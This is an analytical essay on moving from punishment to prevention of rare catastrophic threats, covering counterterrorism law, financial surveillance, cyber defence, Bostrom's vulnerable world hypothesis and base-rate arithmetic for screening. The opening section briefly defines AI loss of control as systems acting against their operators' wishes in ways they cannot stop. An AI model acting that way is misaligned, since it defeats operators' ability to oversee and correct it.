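# Costs and failure modes of shifting institutions from punishment to prevention of rare threats

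## Punishing harm and preventing it

A punitive regime is a body of rules for punishing people after a harm or an offence, based on proof of what they did, as in a murder trial. A preventive regime is a body of rules for intervening before a harm occurs, based on an estimate of what may happen, as in airport baggage screening.

Every modern state both punishes harm and tries to prevent it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several governments deliberately shifted their emphasis from punishment towards prevention to counter terrorism, a rare but very severe threat. Counterterrorism is the best-known case, but the surveillance of bank payments and the defence of computer networks also shifted towards prevention, at different times. Governments and AI companies now have to decide how far to act in advance against two newer dangers, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Catastrophic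 misuse means people using AI to cause mass deaths or comparable damage, and loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. They can draw on decades of experience with the burdens and failures of prevention in the older fields.

### How the two regimes differ

A criminal court judges a past event, which the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. An official who wants to stop an attack next month has no event to prove, only a suspicion, often based on intelligence. In *Pre-Crime and Counter-Terrorism*, the criminologists McCulloch and Pickering (2009) consider intelligence less reliable than evidence because it is a mass of information, much of it meaningless by itself, in which analysts hope to find a pattern.

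Unlike punishment, which applies to people a court has found guilty, prevention applies to anyone who fits an estimate of risk, and screening applies to everyone who boards a plane or holds a bank account. McCulloch and Pickering note that control orders, which restrict a person's movements and contacts, can apply to people whom nobody suspects of a terrorist offence. Australian law also allows its security service to compel such people to answer questions.

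Preventive decisions are also harder to check afterwards. A defendant can answer the evidence at trial and may appeal, but a traveller whom a list keeps off a flight may never learn why, and any remedy depends on what safeguards the legislature chose to add. New evidence can show that a verdict was wrong, because a verdict concerns something that did or did not happen. If police detain a man before he acts, nobody can find out later what he would have done. Philip K. Dick based *The Minority Report* (1956) on this problem, and criminologists took the word "pre-crime" from the story. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, Lucia Zedner, a professor of criminal justice at Oxford, quotes the head of the story's pre-crime police, who says that "the commission of the crime itself is absolute metaphysics" because his officers always get there first.

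Courts convict innocent people and acquit guilty ones, and preventive regimes make similar mistakes. A false positive is a harmless person, payment or event treated as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat that the screening misses. A rule loose enough to catch more real threats will usually flag more harmless cases too. How bad this trade-off is depends on the base rate, which is the share of real threats among everyone or everything screened. Hijackers are a minute share of airline passengers, so even a careful rule has vastly more chances to flag a harmless passenger than to catch a hijacker.

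### Deterrence, attempts and resilience

Punishment also prevents harm, which causes much confusion. Blackstone argued in his *Commentaries*, the eighteenth-century treatise on English law, that all punishment aims to prevent future crimes by reforming the offender, removing his power to offend again, or deterring others by his example. Deterrence still belongs to the punitive regime because the state does nothing to anyone until an offence has occurred and a court has established who committed it. Blackstone distinguished what he called preventive justice on this ground, because it operates "without any crime actually committed by the party", on probable suspicion alone.

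Attempt and conspiracy offences move punishment earlier. They look preventive because a person can commit attempted murder without hurting anyone, but the prosecution must still prove at trial what the defendant did or agreed to do, and that it was aimed at a specific crime. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Future threat* lists them as the major exceptions in a criminal law that otherwise dealt with completed acts.

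Newer terrorism offences fall between punishment and prevention. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes any conduct in preparation for an act of terrorism punishable by up to life imprisonment. The prosecution has to prove the intent, but Zedner points out that the conduct can be buying a map or a railway timetable, which is well short of what a criminal attempt requires. In the 2006 case of *Lodhi*, an Australian appeal court took a similar view of that country's preparation offences, holding that Parliament had meant to reach an offender who "has not decided precisely what he or she intends to do". Both countries' offences keep the trial and the burden of proof, but the harm remains an estimate.

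Resilience means limiting the damage once an attack has succeeded. The Department of Justice's *Shifting from Prosecution to Prevention, Redesigning the Justice Department* (2002) reports that by May 2002 the US government had made more than $607 million available for equipment to respond to attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Such equipment doesn't stop attacks, but it has an advantage over most prevention because it doesn't require guessing who will attack and so makes nobody a suspect. It helps little against a harm too large or too fast to contain.

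### Watching, excluding, restraining, hardening

Preventive measures come in four types. Watching means gathering information about people, payments or machines to identify the dangerous ones. For example, airlines must give passenger records to European authorities, a duty that the legal scholar Valsamis Mitsilegas discusses in *The European Union and Preventive (In)Justice* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Excluding means shutting someone out of a place, a market or a service. For example, the UN Security Council keeps lists of suspected terrorists, and states freeze the assets of the people listed.

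Restraining limits what a particular person can do, as British control orders did. Walen (2013), in a review of the essay collection *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, describes the orders as close to home arrest and notes that the state could use them with no trial pending. Hardening changes the target so that an attack fails no matter who tries it. Installing a software patch is an everyday example.

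In practice the types overlap, because watching identifies people whom the state then excludes or restrains. They differ in how much a false positive harms someone. A harmless traveller whose records pass through a database may never notice, but a harmless person on a sanctions list loses the use of a bank account, possibly for years. Mitsilegas observes that the EU's Court of Justice improved the procedure for people on such lists but declined to rule on whether sanctions so severe and so long amount to criminal ones. If they did, the stronger protections of criminal law would apply. Hardening involves no accusation, but it imposes expense, delay and occasional breakdowns on everyone who uses whatever is hardened.

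### How three regimes moved

In a memorandum to the heads of his department on 8 November 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft announced a change in United States policy: "We must prevent first and prosecute second" (Department of Justice, *Prevention of Acts Threatening Public Safety and National Security*, 2001). He ordered them to share information more widely, improve their analysis of it and coordinate with other agencies, and to report by 15 December what they had done. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported on 9 November that even gathering evidence for prosecutions would come second to prevention.

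In May 2002 the FBI put protection from terrorist attack at the top of a new list of ten priorities. According to the Department of Justice, the bureau planned to raise its counterterrorism force, including its partners in joint task forces, from 2,178 to more than 3,700. The plan took 400 agents off drug cases and 59 each off white-collar and violent crime, and moved 480 of them to counterterrorism. The department also rewrote the FBI's investigative guidelines. Ashcroft argued that agents who may look only into past crimes cannot stop future ones (Kozaryn, 2002, *Ashcroft Revises FBI Guidelines to Counter Terrorism*).

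Prosecution continued, partly as a tool of prevention. Valore's *The FBI's New Paradigm* quotes Ashcroft's warning to terrorists in a speech to mayors and police chiefs: "If you overstay your visa -- even by one day -- we will arrest you." Such an arrest punishes a real but trivial offence, but officials make it because they predict that the person may take part in terrorism.

The British Parliament introduced control orders in spring 2005. After the London bombings that July, the police anti-terrorist branch wrote that it could "no longer wait until the point of attack before intervening" and would sometimes arrest suspects earlier in their planning (quoted in McCulloch and Pickering). The Terrorism Act 2006 then made it an offence to prepare terrorist acts.

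Financial surveillance made the same shift from punishment to prevention over three decades, and it began as a way to help prosecutors. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required American banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 and to keep records that investigators could follow. Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime in 1986. In 1992 it required financial institutions to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) on transactions they suspect. SARs replaced the criminal referral form, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*, a chronology by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. The purpose of the 1992 requirement was still largely punitive. A FinCEN timeline says it was introduced because law enforcement needed more information for its investigations.

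The Patriot Act of October 2001 added terrorist financing to the anti-money-laundering system, which had been designed to find the proceeds of past crimes. The system now also had to detect money intended for future crimes, which may come from a legal source. The Act required banks to look more closely at who their customers were, barred them from dealing with foreign shell banks and extended anti-money-laundering programmes to all financial institutions. According to FinCEN's timeline, the duty to file suspicious activity reports (SARs) also spread to securities brokers in 2002, currency dealers and futures merchants in 2003, certain insurers in 2005 and mutual funds in 2006.

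Computer intrusion was also first handled by the courts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 made it a federal crime to break into many kinds of computers, and in 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. Meanwhile, network owners were learning to block hostile traffic and patch flaws before anyone exploited them. Governments later made some of this compulsory. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has set deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to use.

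The authorities also started to go after the intruders' equipment. In 2011 they obtained a court order against Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, seized the servers that controlled it and sent the infected machines a command to stop. The civil complaint behind the order named all thirteen defendants as "John Doe". The authorities could stop the culprits without knowing who they were, whereas a criminal trial would have required identifying them.

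### What was new after 2001

Institutions have long tried to prevent harm. The first instructions to London's police, in 1829, made preventing crime the force's main aim, and the Home Office's *Definition of policing by consent* (2012) lists it first among the principles of British policing, as an alternative to military force and severe punishment. A constable on patrol acts before there is a crime. Driver licensing also acts before anyone is hurt, by requiring people to show they can drive.

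Blackstone describes something closer to a control order. A justice of the peace could require a person who threatened others, or who went about with "unusual weapons", to find sureties. These were people who would owe the Crown a sum of money along with him if he broke the peace. If he found none, the justice could jail him until he did.

Scholars have also disputed the claim that prevention is a new paradigm. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive Justice*, credits Andrew Ashworth and Zedner with showing that concern for prevention goes back to the beginnings of the modern liberal state. Zedner contrasted a "pre-crime" society with a "post-crime" one in the 2007 article *Pre-crime and post-criminology?*, but conceded that the contrast oversimplifies. The Australian government first defended its preventive terrorism laws as an exceptional answer to an exceptional threat, but *Prevention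 and Pre-emption in Australia's Domestic Anti-terrorism Legislation* finds that they have much in common with preventive measures elsewhere in Australian law.

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer goes furthest in likening prevention to punishment. In Walen's account, Schauer holds that criminal and preventive justice differ only in degree: in their procedures and in how much proof they require. On this view, if the state could be as certain of a future crime as a court must be of a past one, detaining the person in advance might be no worse than imprisoning them afterwards. Walen objects that this ignores choice, because punishment responds to a decision to do wrong, while preventive detention happens before the person has decided. The objection is strong against detention but very weak against a software patch, so how far prevention departs from punishment depends a good deal on the type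 of measure.

After 2001, prevention changed in how widely it applied and how it was carried out. Mitsilegas identifies three shifts in European law: from investigating acts to acting on suspicion, from monitoring particular targets to monitoring everybody, and, underlying both, from a focus on the past to a focus on the future. The move to general surveillance breaks most clearly with Blackstone's sureties. Passenger screening begins without an accuser or a named suspect, whereas a private person seeking sureties had to swear to a justice that he feared a particular individual, show cause for the fear, and swear that he was not acting out of malice.

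McCulloch and Pickering see the merging of national security with criminal justice as the new development. Security services had always collected information on people who had committed no crime. Under the new laws they could in some cases compel people to provide it, and the information could lead to detention or a control order, or be used in a prosecution. Offences of association, once minor, now carried long prison sentences. These measures also had precedents, which McCulloch and Pickering trace to colonial counter-insurgency and the war on drugs. Their article is openly critical, and it documents what the new laws permitted much better than how often anyone used them.

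The other change Mitsilegas stresses is that private companies now do some of the preventive work. Governments had already enlisted banks against money laundering, and after 2001 they extended this model to airlines, telephone companies and eventually online platforms. Employees of these companies are now often the first to decide whether someone looks like a threat.

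## The argument for acting first

Punishing people only after a harm has one great advantage: the state leaves alone everybody who has done nothing. Alan Dershowitz, an American criminal lawyer and law professor, grants this in *The Preventative State* (2009). He calls deterrence the default in most democracies for powers such as waging war or confining dangerous people, and regards the requirement of a past harm as an important check on abuse. Anyone who wants to act sooner therefore has to explain why punishment is not enough. For rare and severe threats the case has four premises:

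1. The harm would be too large, or too hard to reverse, for anyone to compensate.
2. Punishment would not deter the people who would cause it, and courts could not make them pay.
3. Officials can foresee the harm well enough to act on it.
4. Acting costs less than the harm it can be expected to avert.

All four conditions have to hold. Even if a harm would be enormous and the people who would cause it can't be deterred, a preventive measure can be a mistake because nobody could see the harm coming, or because the measure does more damage than it prevents.

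### Damages afterwards or rules beforehand

Economists arrived at similar premises by studying ordinary accidents. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared two ways of making people take care: liability, under which whoever causes an accident pays damages afterwards, and regulation, under which an authority sets safety rules beforehand. Like criminal punishment, damages come after the harm and work by deterrence.

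Suppose a chemical company owns a storage tank with a 1 in 500 chance of leaking in any year, and a leak would do $50 million of damage. A shut-off valve that costs $30,000 a year would stop four out of five leaks. The valve would prevent an average of $80,000 of damage a year, so it is worth installing. A company that expects to pay for all the damage from a leak will install it without being told to.

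Shavell identifies four factors that determine whether liability is enough. One is whether the company can pay. If it owns only $10 million, a leak bankrupts it and other people bear the remaining $40 million in losses. The valve then saves the company just $16,000 a year on average, so it won't buy one. An AI developer would have the same weak incentive if its system could do more damage than the company was worth. Another factor is whether the company would be sued. It may escape a lawsuit if the leak takes years to make anyone ill, or could have come from several plants. If the chance of being sued is one in four, the valve saves the company only $20,000 a year on average, and again it won't buy one. In both situations, a rule requiring the valve works better than the threat of damages.

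The remaining factors, knowledge and administrative cost, often favour liability. Companies usually know more about their own risks than an authority does, and a regulator who misunderstands the tank may demand a useless valve or overlook a dangerous pipe. Inspectors also have to visit every tank, while courts deal only with those that leak. Rules in advance therefore make most sense when the people responsible couldn't pay or would escape a lawsuit, when the authority knows at least as much about the danger as they do, and when checking everyone is cheap. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control for typical accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation.

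A suicide bomber can neither pay damages nor stand trial, so terrorism is an extreme case for setting rules in advance on those two points. The case is weak on the other two, because the bomber knows the plan and the authorities do not, and checking every passenger is expensive. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may never pay.

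### Harm that a society cannot absorb

Deterrence relies on punishing crimes after they happen, and Dershowitz points out that this presupposes a society able to withstand the first one. Society can absorb a murder or a robbery, however terrible for the victim, but it may not be able to absorb an attack with a weapon that kills tens of thousands of people. Leaders who could stop such an attack will be tempted to act before it happens.

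The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers far larger harms in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). His threshold for the "devastation" of civilization is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% for over a decade. An event of that size might leave no court to try the culprits and nobody able to compensate the survivors.

One objection is that irreversibility alone does not justify acting first. Every murder is irreversible, yet the criminal law has mostly waited until someone kills or tries to. The size of the harm matters more, and very few threats come near Bostrom's threshold. He describes even the attacks of 11 September as insignificantly small by the standards of his paper. A government that cites nuclear terrorism to justify detaining people suspected of planning a pipe bomb attack has not shown that the pipe bomb is too large a harm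 to absorb.

Dershowitz would reply that a harm need not end civilization to change how many mistakes a society should accept. For convictions, even for murder, he accepts the old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. But the maxim developed around crimes with few victims, and he doubts that it is better for ten potential mass terrorists to go free than for one innocent suspect to be detained for a limited time.

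The distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the time limit. Dershowitz would allow detention long enough to determine that the suspect "is not a potential terrorist". Investigators can hardly show that someone will never plant a bomb, so detention on these terms could last for years.

### People whom punishment does not deter

Dershowitz's main example is the suicide terrorist. Punishment deters people who weigh what they stand to lose, but the hijackers of 2001 welcomed death and expected a reward in paradise that no state could match or take away. Dershowitz notes that a government might deter such people by threatening their families, as the Nazis did, but rules this out as immoral. He compares suicide terrorists to "madmen", who Blackstone wrote should not be free to act because they cannot answer for their actions.

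But the bomber seldom works alone. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, American Values*, accepts that the foot soldier probably cannot be deterred but argues that deterrence may work on the financiers, recruiters, leaders and state supporters behind him. Most of them intend to stay alive. If an attack needs money, training and a safe country to plan it in, deterring the suppliers of any one of these may be enough to stop it.

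Deterrence has also worked against states that looked too dangerous to leave alone. Dershowitz recalls that some American strategists under President Truman wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it was still militarily weak. The government declined, and forty years of deterrence followed without a war between the two countries. Luck may have helped a good deal. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding a nuclear war in that period was less than 50%.

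Bostrom's hypothesis is the best answer to Fisher, because it concerns attacks that need no organisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

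The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

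Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would kill on a mass scale even if certain to be caught, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, the certainty of capture would not save civilization. Making the group smaller would help little. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks the true figure is about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of willing killers needed to devastate civilization is therefore uncertain by several factors of ten, and halving the group covers less than a third of one such factor on a logarithmic scale. He estimates that this would remove only 5 or 10% of the risk, so a threat of punishment that deterred half the group would achieve no more than that.

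Bostrom thinks preventive policing would work if it were good enough to intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

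*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges Bostrom's assumptions, objecting that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development may not continue. The first objection is weak, because Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. The second is stronger, since he himself favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research, though he considers halting technology altogether unrealistic and ruinous. The hypothesis is also conditional. It shows that some possible technologies would defeat punishment completely, but leaves open whether anyone will invent one. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

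### Seeing the harm coming

Dershowitz argues that predicting a crime is more like judging a past one than people suppose. Jurors also work with probabilities, because they did not see the crime, and judges already predict behaviour when they set bail or pass sentence. Forecasters even have an advantage, because they can check their predictions against what happens and learn from their errors.

Dershowitz supports prevention in some cases, but his historical examples are discouraging. The nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso claimed to recognise born criminals by the shape of their skulls, and Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck later claimed to identify future delinquents at age three from their family relationships. Before the Holocaust, Germany sterilised 400,000 people under a law to prevent "genetically diseased offspring", at a time when eugenicists in several countries believed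 sterilisation could prevent crime.

Physical predictions can also go badly wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons and thought it could be from 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute. Dershowitz's point about learning from errors applies best to frequent events. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, but nobody has seen enough attacks with weapons of mass destruction to learn how to predict them.

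Prevention doesn't always require identifying the culprit. A regulator can require valves on tanks without knowing which tank will leak. Similarly, Bostrom proposes background checks in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. Officials need to know what kind of harm is possible and which materials it requires, which is often much easier than telling a rare attacker from millions of harmless people.

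Bostrom also warns against waiting for better foresight. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass murder. The warning time could be hours or days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He therefore suggests that states might build the system in advance and hold most of its powers in reserve. The timing problem is real, but this solution comes close to dropping the third premise, because the state would be building its most intrusive powers before anyone could name the threat they were for.

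### The decision rule

A simple formula expresses the fourth premise. Act when

p × r × L > c,

where p is the chance of the harm, r is the share of that risk which the measure removes, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and c is the full cost of acting. Dershowitz proposes a rougher version, which compares the seriousness of the harm, discounted by its unlikelihood, with the costs of successful and failed pre-emption. He doubts that anyone can measure all the quantities but thinks that rough figures still help.

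For the storage tank, p is 1/500, r is 0.8 and L is $50 million, so the left side comes to $80,000 a year. A valve that costs $30,000 would be worth installing if it had no other costs. But if it also closes by mistake four times a year, and each false alarm halts production at a loss of $15,000, the full cost rises to $90,000 and the company is better off without it. A planner who counted only the price of the valve would wrongly install it.

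The precautionary principle holds that regulators should avoid any step that creates a risk of harm, without waiting for clear evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle, taken literally, "leads in no direction at all", because precautions carry risks as well. A regulator who holds back a new drug until it is proven safe protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die of the disease in the meantime. Sunstein calls these dangers "substitute risks". In practice, people apply precaution selectively. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, observes that Europeans favoured it for genetically modified food and global warming while Americans wanted something closer to proof, and that over Iraq the United States favoured precaution while France and Germany asked for clearer evidence.

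A supporter of prevention can accept all of this and include the substitute risks in c. A harder problem is that the formula adds up costs without regard to who bears them. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes this complaint about Sunstein's cost-benefit analysis in his 2008 review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books. This hardly matters for the valve, since the company that pays for it is also the one that might leak. But preventive detention makes millions of people slightly safer by locking up a few for years, and a total that favours it doesn't make it fair to those few.

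### When the loss is enormous

For a catastrophe, the formula can justify prevention even when the risk is very small. If world output is about $100 trillion a year, halving it for ten years, which is roughly Bostrom's threshold, loses $500 trillion, not counting the deaths. A measure that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is more than 1 in 50,000. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 5 million when the event has never happened. With a larger loss, the required chance is even smaller, and for human extinction some people would set it at practically zero.

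Very expensive measures can also pass a cost-benefit test. Bostrom suggests that his Panopticon, which would put a camera around every person's neck, would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person per year. That is roughly $1 trillion a year. If it halved the risk of catastrophe, a yearly risk of 1 in 250 would be enough to justify it on financial grounds alone.

American courts have already tried a rule of this kind, as Dershowitz recounts. Judge Learned Hand held that whether the state may restrict speech depends on the gravity of the evil "discounted by its improbability". In 1951 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold the convictions of the American Communist Party's leaders. The party was so weak that it had only a minuscule chance of overthrowing the government, but an overthrow would have been so grave that the low probability hardly counted. In 1969 the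 Court began requiring the danger to be both likely and imminent, so a severe enough harm could no longer make up for a tiny probability.

Vice President Dick Cheney went further than Hand. Two months after 11 September, he learned that a former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden that August. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney said that if there was even a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty".

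A one per cent chance of a nuclear explosion in a city is very high and does deserve a large effort, and ABC News' *Who's Counting*, a column on mathematics, notes that smaller chances can also justify action. But Cheney's doctrine treats the chance as a certainty. Suppose the explosion would do $1 trillion of damage and a measure would halve the risk. At a one per cent chance, the measure is worth up to $5 billion, but under the doctrine it is worth up to $500 billion. The doctrine also removes any reason to find out whether the scientists were helping, even though a cheap investigation might have shown that the chance was close to zero or much higher than one per cent.

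Waldron describes how American officials, suspecting that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets in digital images, filled Grand Central Station in New York with soldiers at various times in 2003. The suspicion turned out to have little or no basis. He adds that the doctrine would justify torturing a prisoner on a slight chance that he knew where a bomb was. No government could follow it consistently, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration obviously did not react to every one per cent threat as if it were certain. It must have chosen among them on some other basis.

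The doctrine cannot guide a decision when acting and waiting could each lead to catastrophe. In 1942, Manhattan Project physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a one per cent chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure. Testing the bomb would have risked all life on Earth, while waiting would have risked leaving Hitler as the only leader with a bomb. If they had treated each danger as a certainty, they would have had to both test the bomb and not test it. To decide, they would have had to compare the probabilities, which Cheney wanted to avoid.

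In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, acting first led to disaster. President Bush defended the invasion by saying that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long. The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction. According to Waldron, the war caused the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, a civil war, and an occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere.

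Waldron thinks that officials who sincerely believed Saddam Hussein had the weapons would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. But the harm also required Saddam to use them against the United States or its allies, or to give them to terrorists. If the chance of that was one in twenty, a one in five chance of weapons becomes a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe. The second premise was also doubtful. A New York Times editorial that Dershowitz quotes accepted that terrorist groups without territory have little to lose from retaliation, but left open whether this was true of Saddam, who had a country to lose. The consequences of the war were also uncertain, and at worst catastrophic. Waldron also believes that some officials wanted the invasion for other reasons and used the weapons to persuade the public. If he is right, the idea that a small chance was enough made their case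 much easier to make.

Bostrom recognises the same danger in his own proposal. A surveillance system strong enough to stop every mass murderer could also protect a despot from every rebellion. A world government would create a single point of failure, because a regime that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system held in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and that its designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used it. He admits that whether this would work needs more study, and he does not say whether the world should build such a system.

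To include this danger in the formula, let q be the chance that the measure itself causes a catastrophe, and M the loss if it does. The rule then becomes to act when p × r × L exceeds c + q × M. If lasting tyranny would be about as bad as the devastation the measure was meant to prevent, L and M are roughly equal. When both are huge, the ordinary costs hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether p × r is greater than q. In the Panopticon example, p × r was 1 in 500 a year. If the system added more than that to the yearly chance of permanent tyranny, it would make the world more dangerous. An enormous L is therefore enough on its own to justify a measure only if the measure could not cause a disaster of the same size.

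The risk of abuse favours narrow measures over general ones. Customer checks by DNA companies would remove much less risk than watching everyone, but they would be of little use to a dictator. Bostrom also suggests starting with narrow measures, though he warns that they would protect against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

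## False positives when threats are rare

The downsides of a preventive measure include the harm it does to people it wrongly treats as threats. When threats are rare, these people usually outnumber the real threats many times over, even if the screening is extremely accurate.

### Calculating precision

Suppose the US government screens 300 million people for terrorist plotters, and 3,000 of them are plotting, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its test flags 99% of the plotters (the detection rate) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (the false positive rate). No existing test of people's intentions is nearly this accurate.

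The test flags 2,970 plotters. It also flags 0.1% of the other 299,997,000 people, which is about 300,000. Investigators get a list of roughly 303,000 names, and just under 1% of them belong to plotters. This percentage is the test's precision, the share of alarms that point to a real threat.

The general formula follows from the same steps. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Real threats that the test flags make up b × d of the population, and harmless people whom it flags make up (1 − b) × f. So

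precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so the test flags about f / (b × d) harmless people for each real threat it catches, or 101 in the example. A test that caught every plotter would add only 30 names to the list and leave the precision at about 1%. Reducing the false positive rate f improves precision much more. Cutting f to 1 in 10,000 raises the precision to 9%, and cutting it to 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate, raises it to about 50%.

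When threats are rare, most of the people a test flags can be harmless, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless person in a thousand. Most people find this surprising because they expect anyone flagged by such a test to be almost certainly guilty. That conclusion ignores how many harmless people there are, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

The same test is much better at clearing people. Someone it doesn't flag has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a plotter, down from 1 in 100,000 before the test. This drop is less impressive than it sounds, because almost everybody was harmless to begin with.

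There may also be far fewer than 3,000 plotters. If there were 30, the test would still flag 300,000 harmless people, and only one flagged person in 10,000 would be a plotter. The same arithmetic applies to watchlists, to banks looking for terrorist payments, and to AI companies screening their users for would-be mass murderers.

### Testing twice

One remedy is to give everyone on the list a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it flags 2,940 of the 2,970 plotters but only 300 of the 300,000 harmless people. Precision rises from 1% to 91%, but the two tests together miss 60 plotters instead of 30. The loss is greater with weaker tests. If each detects 70% of plotters, the two together detect only 49%.

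Independence here means that a harmless person whom the original test flagged is no more likely than anyone else to fail the new one. Real tests rarely work like that. Consider a farmer who buys fertiliser in bulk and pays cash. If both tests look at purchases, both will probably flag him, and for the same reason. The new test then removes far fewer false positives, as these figures show:

| Screening | Plotters flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
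|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 2,970 | 300,000 | 1% |
| Two independent tests | 2,940 | 300 | 91% |
| New test repeats a tenth of the false positives | 2,940 | 30,000 | 9% |
| New test repeats half of the false positives | 2,940 | 150,000 | 2% |

Bad records cause shared errors too. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a report by an expert committee advising the US government, describes how hard it is to match one person's records across databases. People change their names and addresses, clerks misspell them, and some people share a Social Security number. Linked data tends to be as inaccurate as the worst of its sources. If a database attaches a stranger's purchases to the farmer's name, every test that uses the database will be wrong about him.

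The committee also considered combining different kinds of evidence, such as meetings of known terrorists, unusual money transfers and purchases of explosives. To do this properly, analysts need the probability of an attack given all three. They can calculate it from simpler probabilities if they assume that some of the signals are independent, but attacks are so rare that this assumption is extremely hard to check. If it is wrong, an agency could easily report 91% precision when the true figure was 9%.

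### Too few plotters to learn from

The example also assumed that the government knew its test's error rates. After 2001, many officials hoped that data mining, the search for predictive patterns in large collections of records, would produce such a test. Three reports on the idea reached sceptical conclusions.

In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Harper, a privacy analyst, compared data mining for terrorists with the commercial uses that had inspired it. Companies that detect credit card fraud learn from many thousands of known frauds a year, and marketers study millions of purchases. Even so, more than 90% of the people marketers pick out as likely customers typically don't buy. The United States had suffered only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently, so a computer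 had almost nothing to learn from.

The National Research Council committee reached a similar view by comparing the detection of terrorists with baggage screening. Software can learn to find weapons in luggage because many passengers pack forbidden items, often by accident, and an inspector can open the bag to see whether the software was right. The committee knew of no data set that included both terrorists and other people, correctly labelled. An agency can estimate its false positives by investigating a sample of the people it flags. Estimating how many terrorists it misses is much harder, because it would have to find them among the millions it cleared.

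A program with no past cases to learn from can still look for unusual behavior, but harmless people often behave unusually, and the program will flag more of them as it checks more habits. If it checks 100 unrelated habits, each of which is unusual in one person in a hundred, it will flag about 63% of the population for at least one. The committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

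The US Defense Department asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether models could anticipate attacks on the scale of 11 September or larger. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) concluded that no credible method existed and that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have never happened. It also found almost no discussion of how many false alarms would be acceptable.

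Officials hoped war games would help, but JASON thought the planned games avoided the main difficulty. In one exercise, players had to look for at least three plots within a short period, so they knew there was something to find. A realistic game would run many times, and the right answer would usually be that no attack was coming. The clues to the 2001 attacks are easy to pick out now, but that doesn't show anyone could have told them apart from the false clues beforehand.

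Terrorists also adapt, unlike earthquakes or diseases. JASON imagined a camera system that recognised anyone on a watchlist and shut down the airport. An attacker who suspected it existed would wear a disguise. Attackers might also set off false alarms deliberately to get the defenders to make the system less sensitive. JASON considered the detection problem essentially unsolvable if attackers have time to plan counter-moves.

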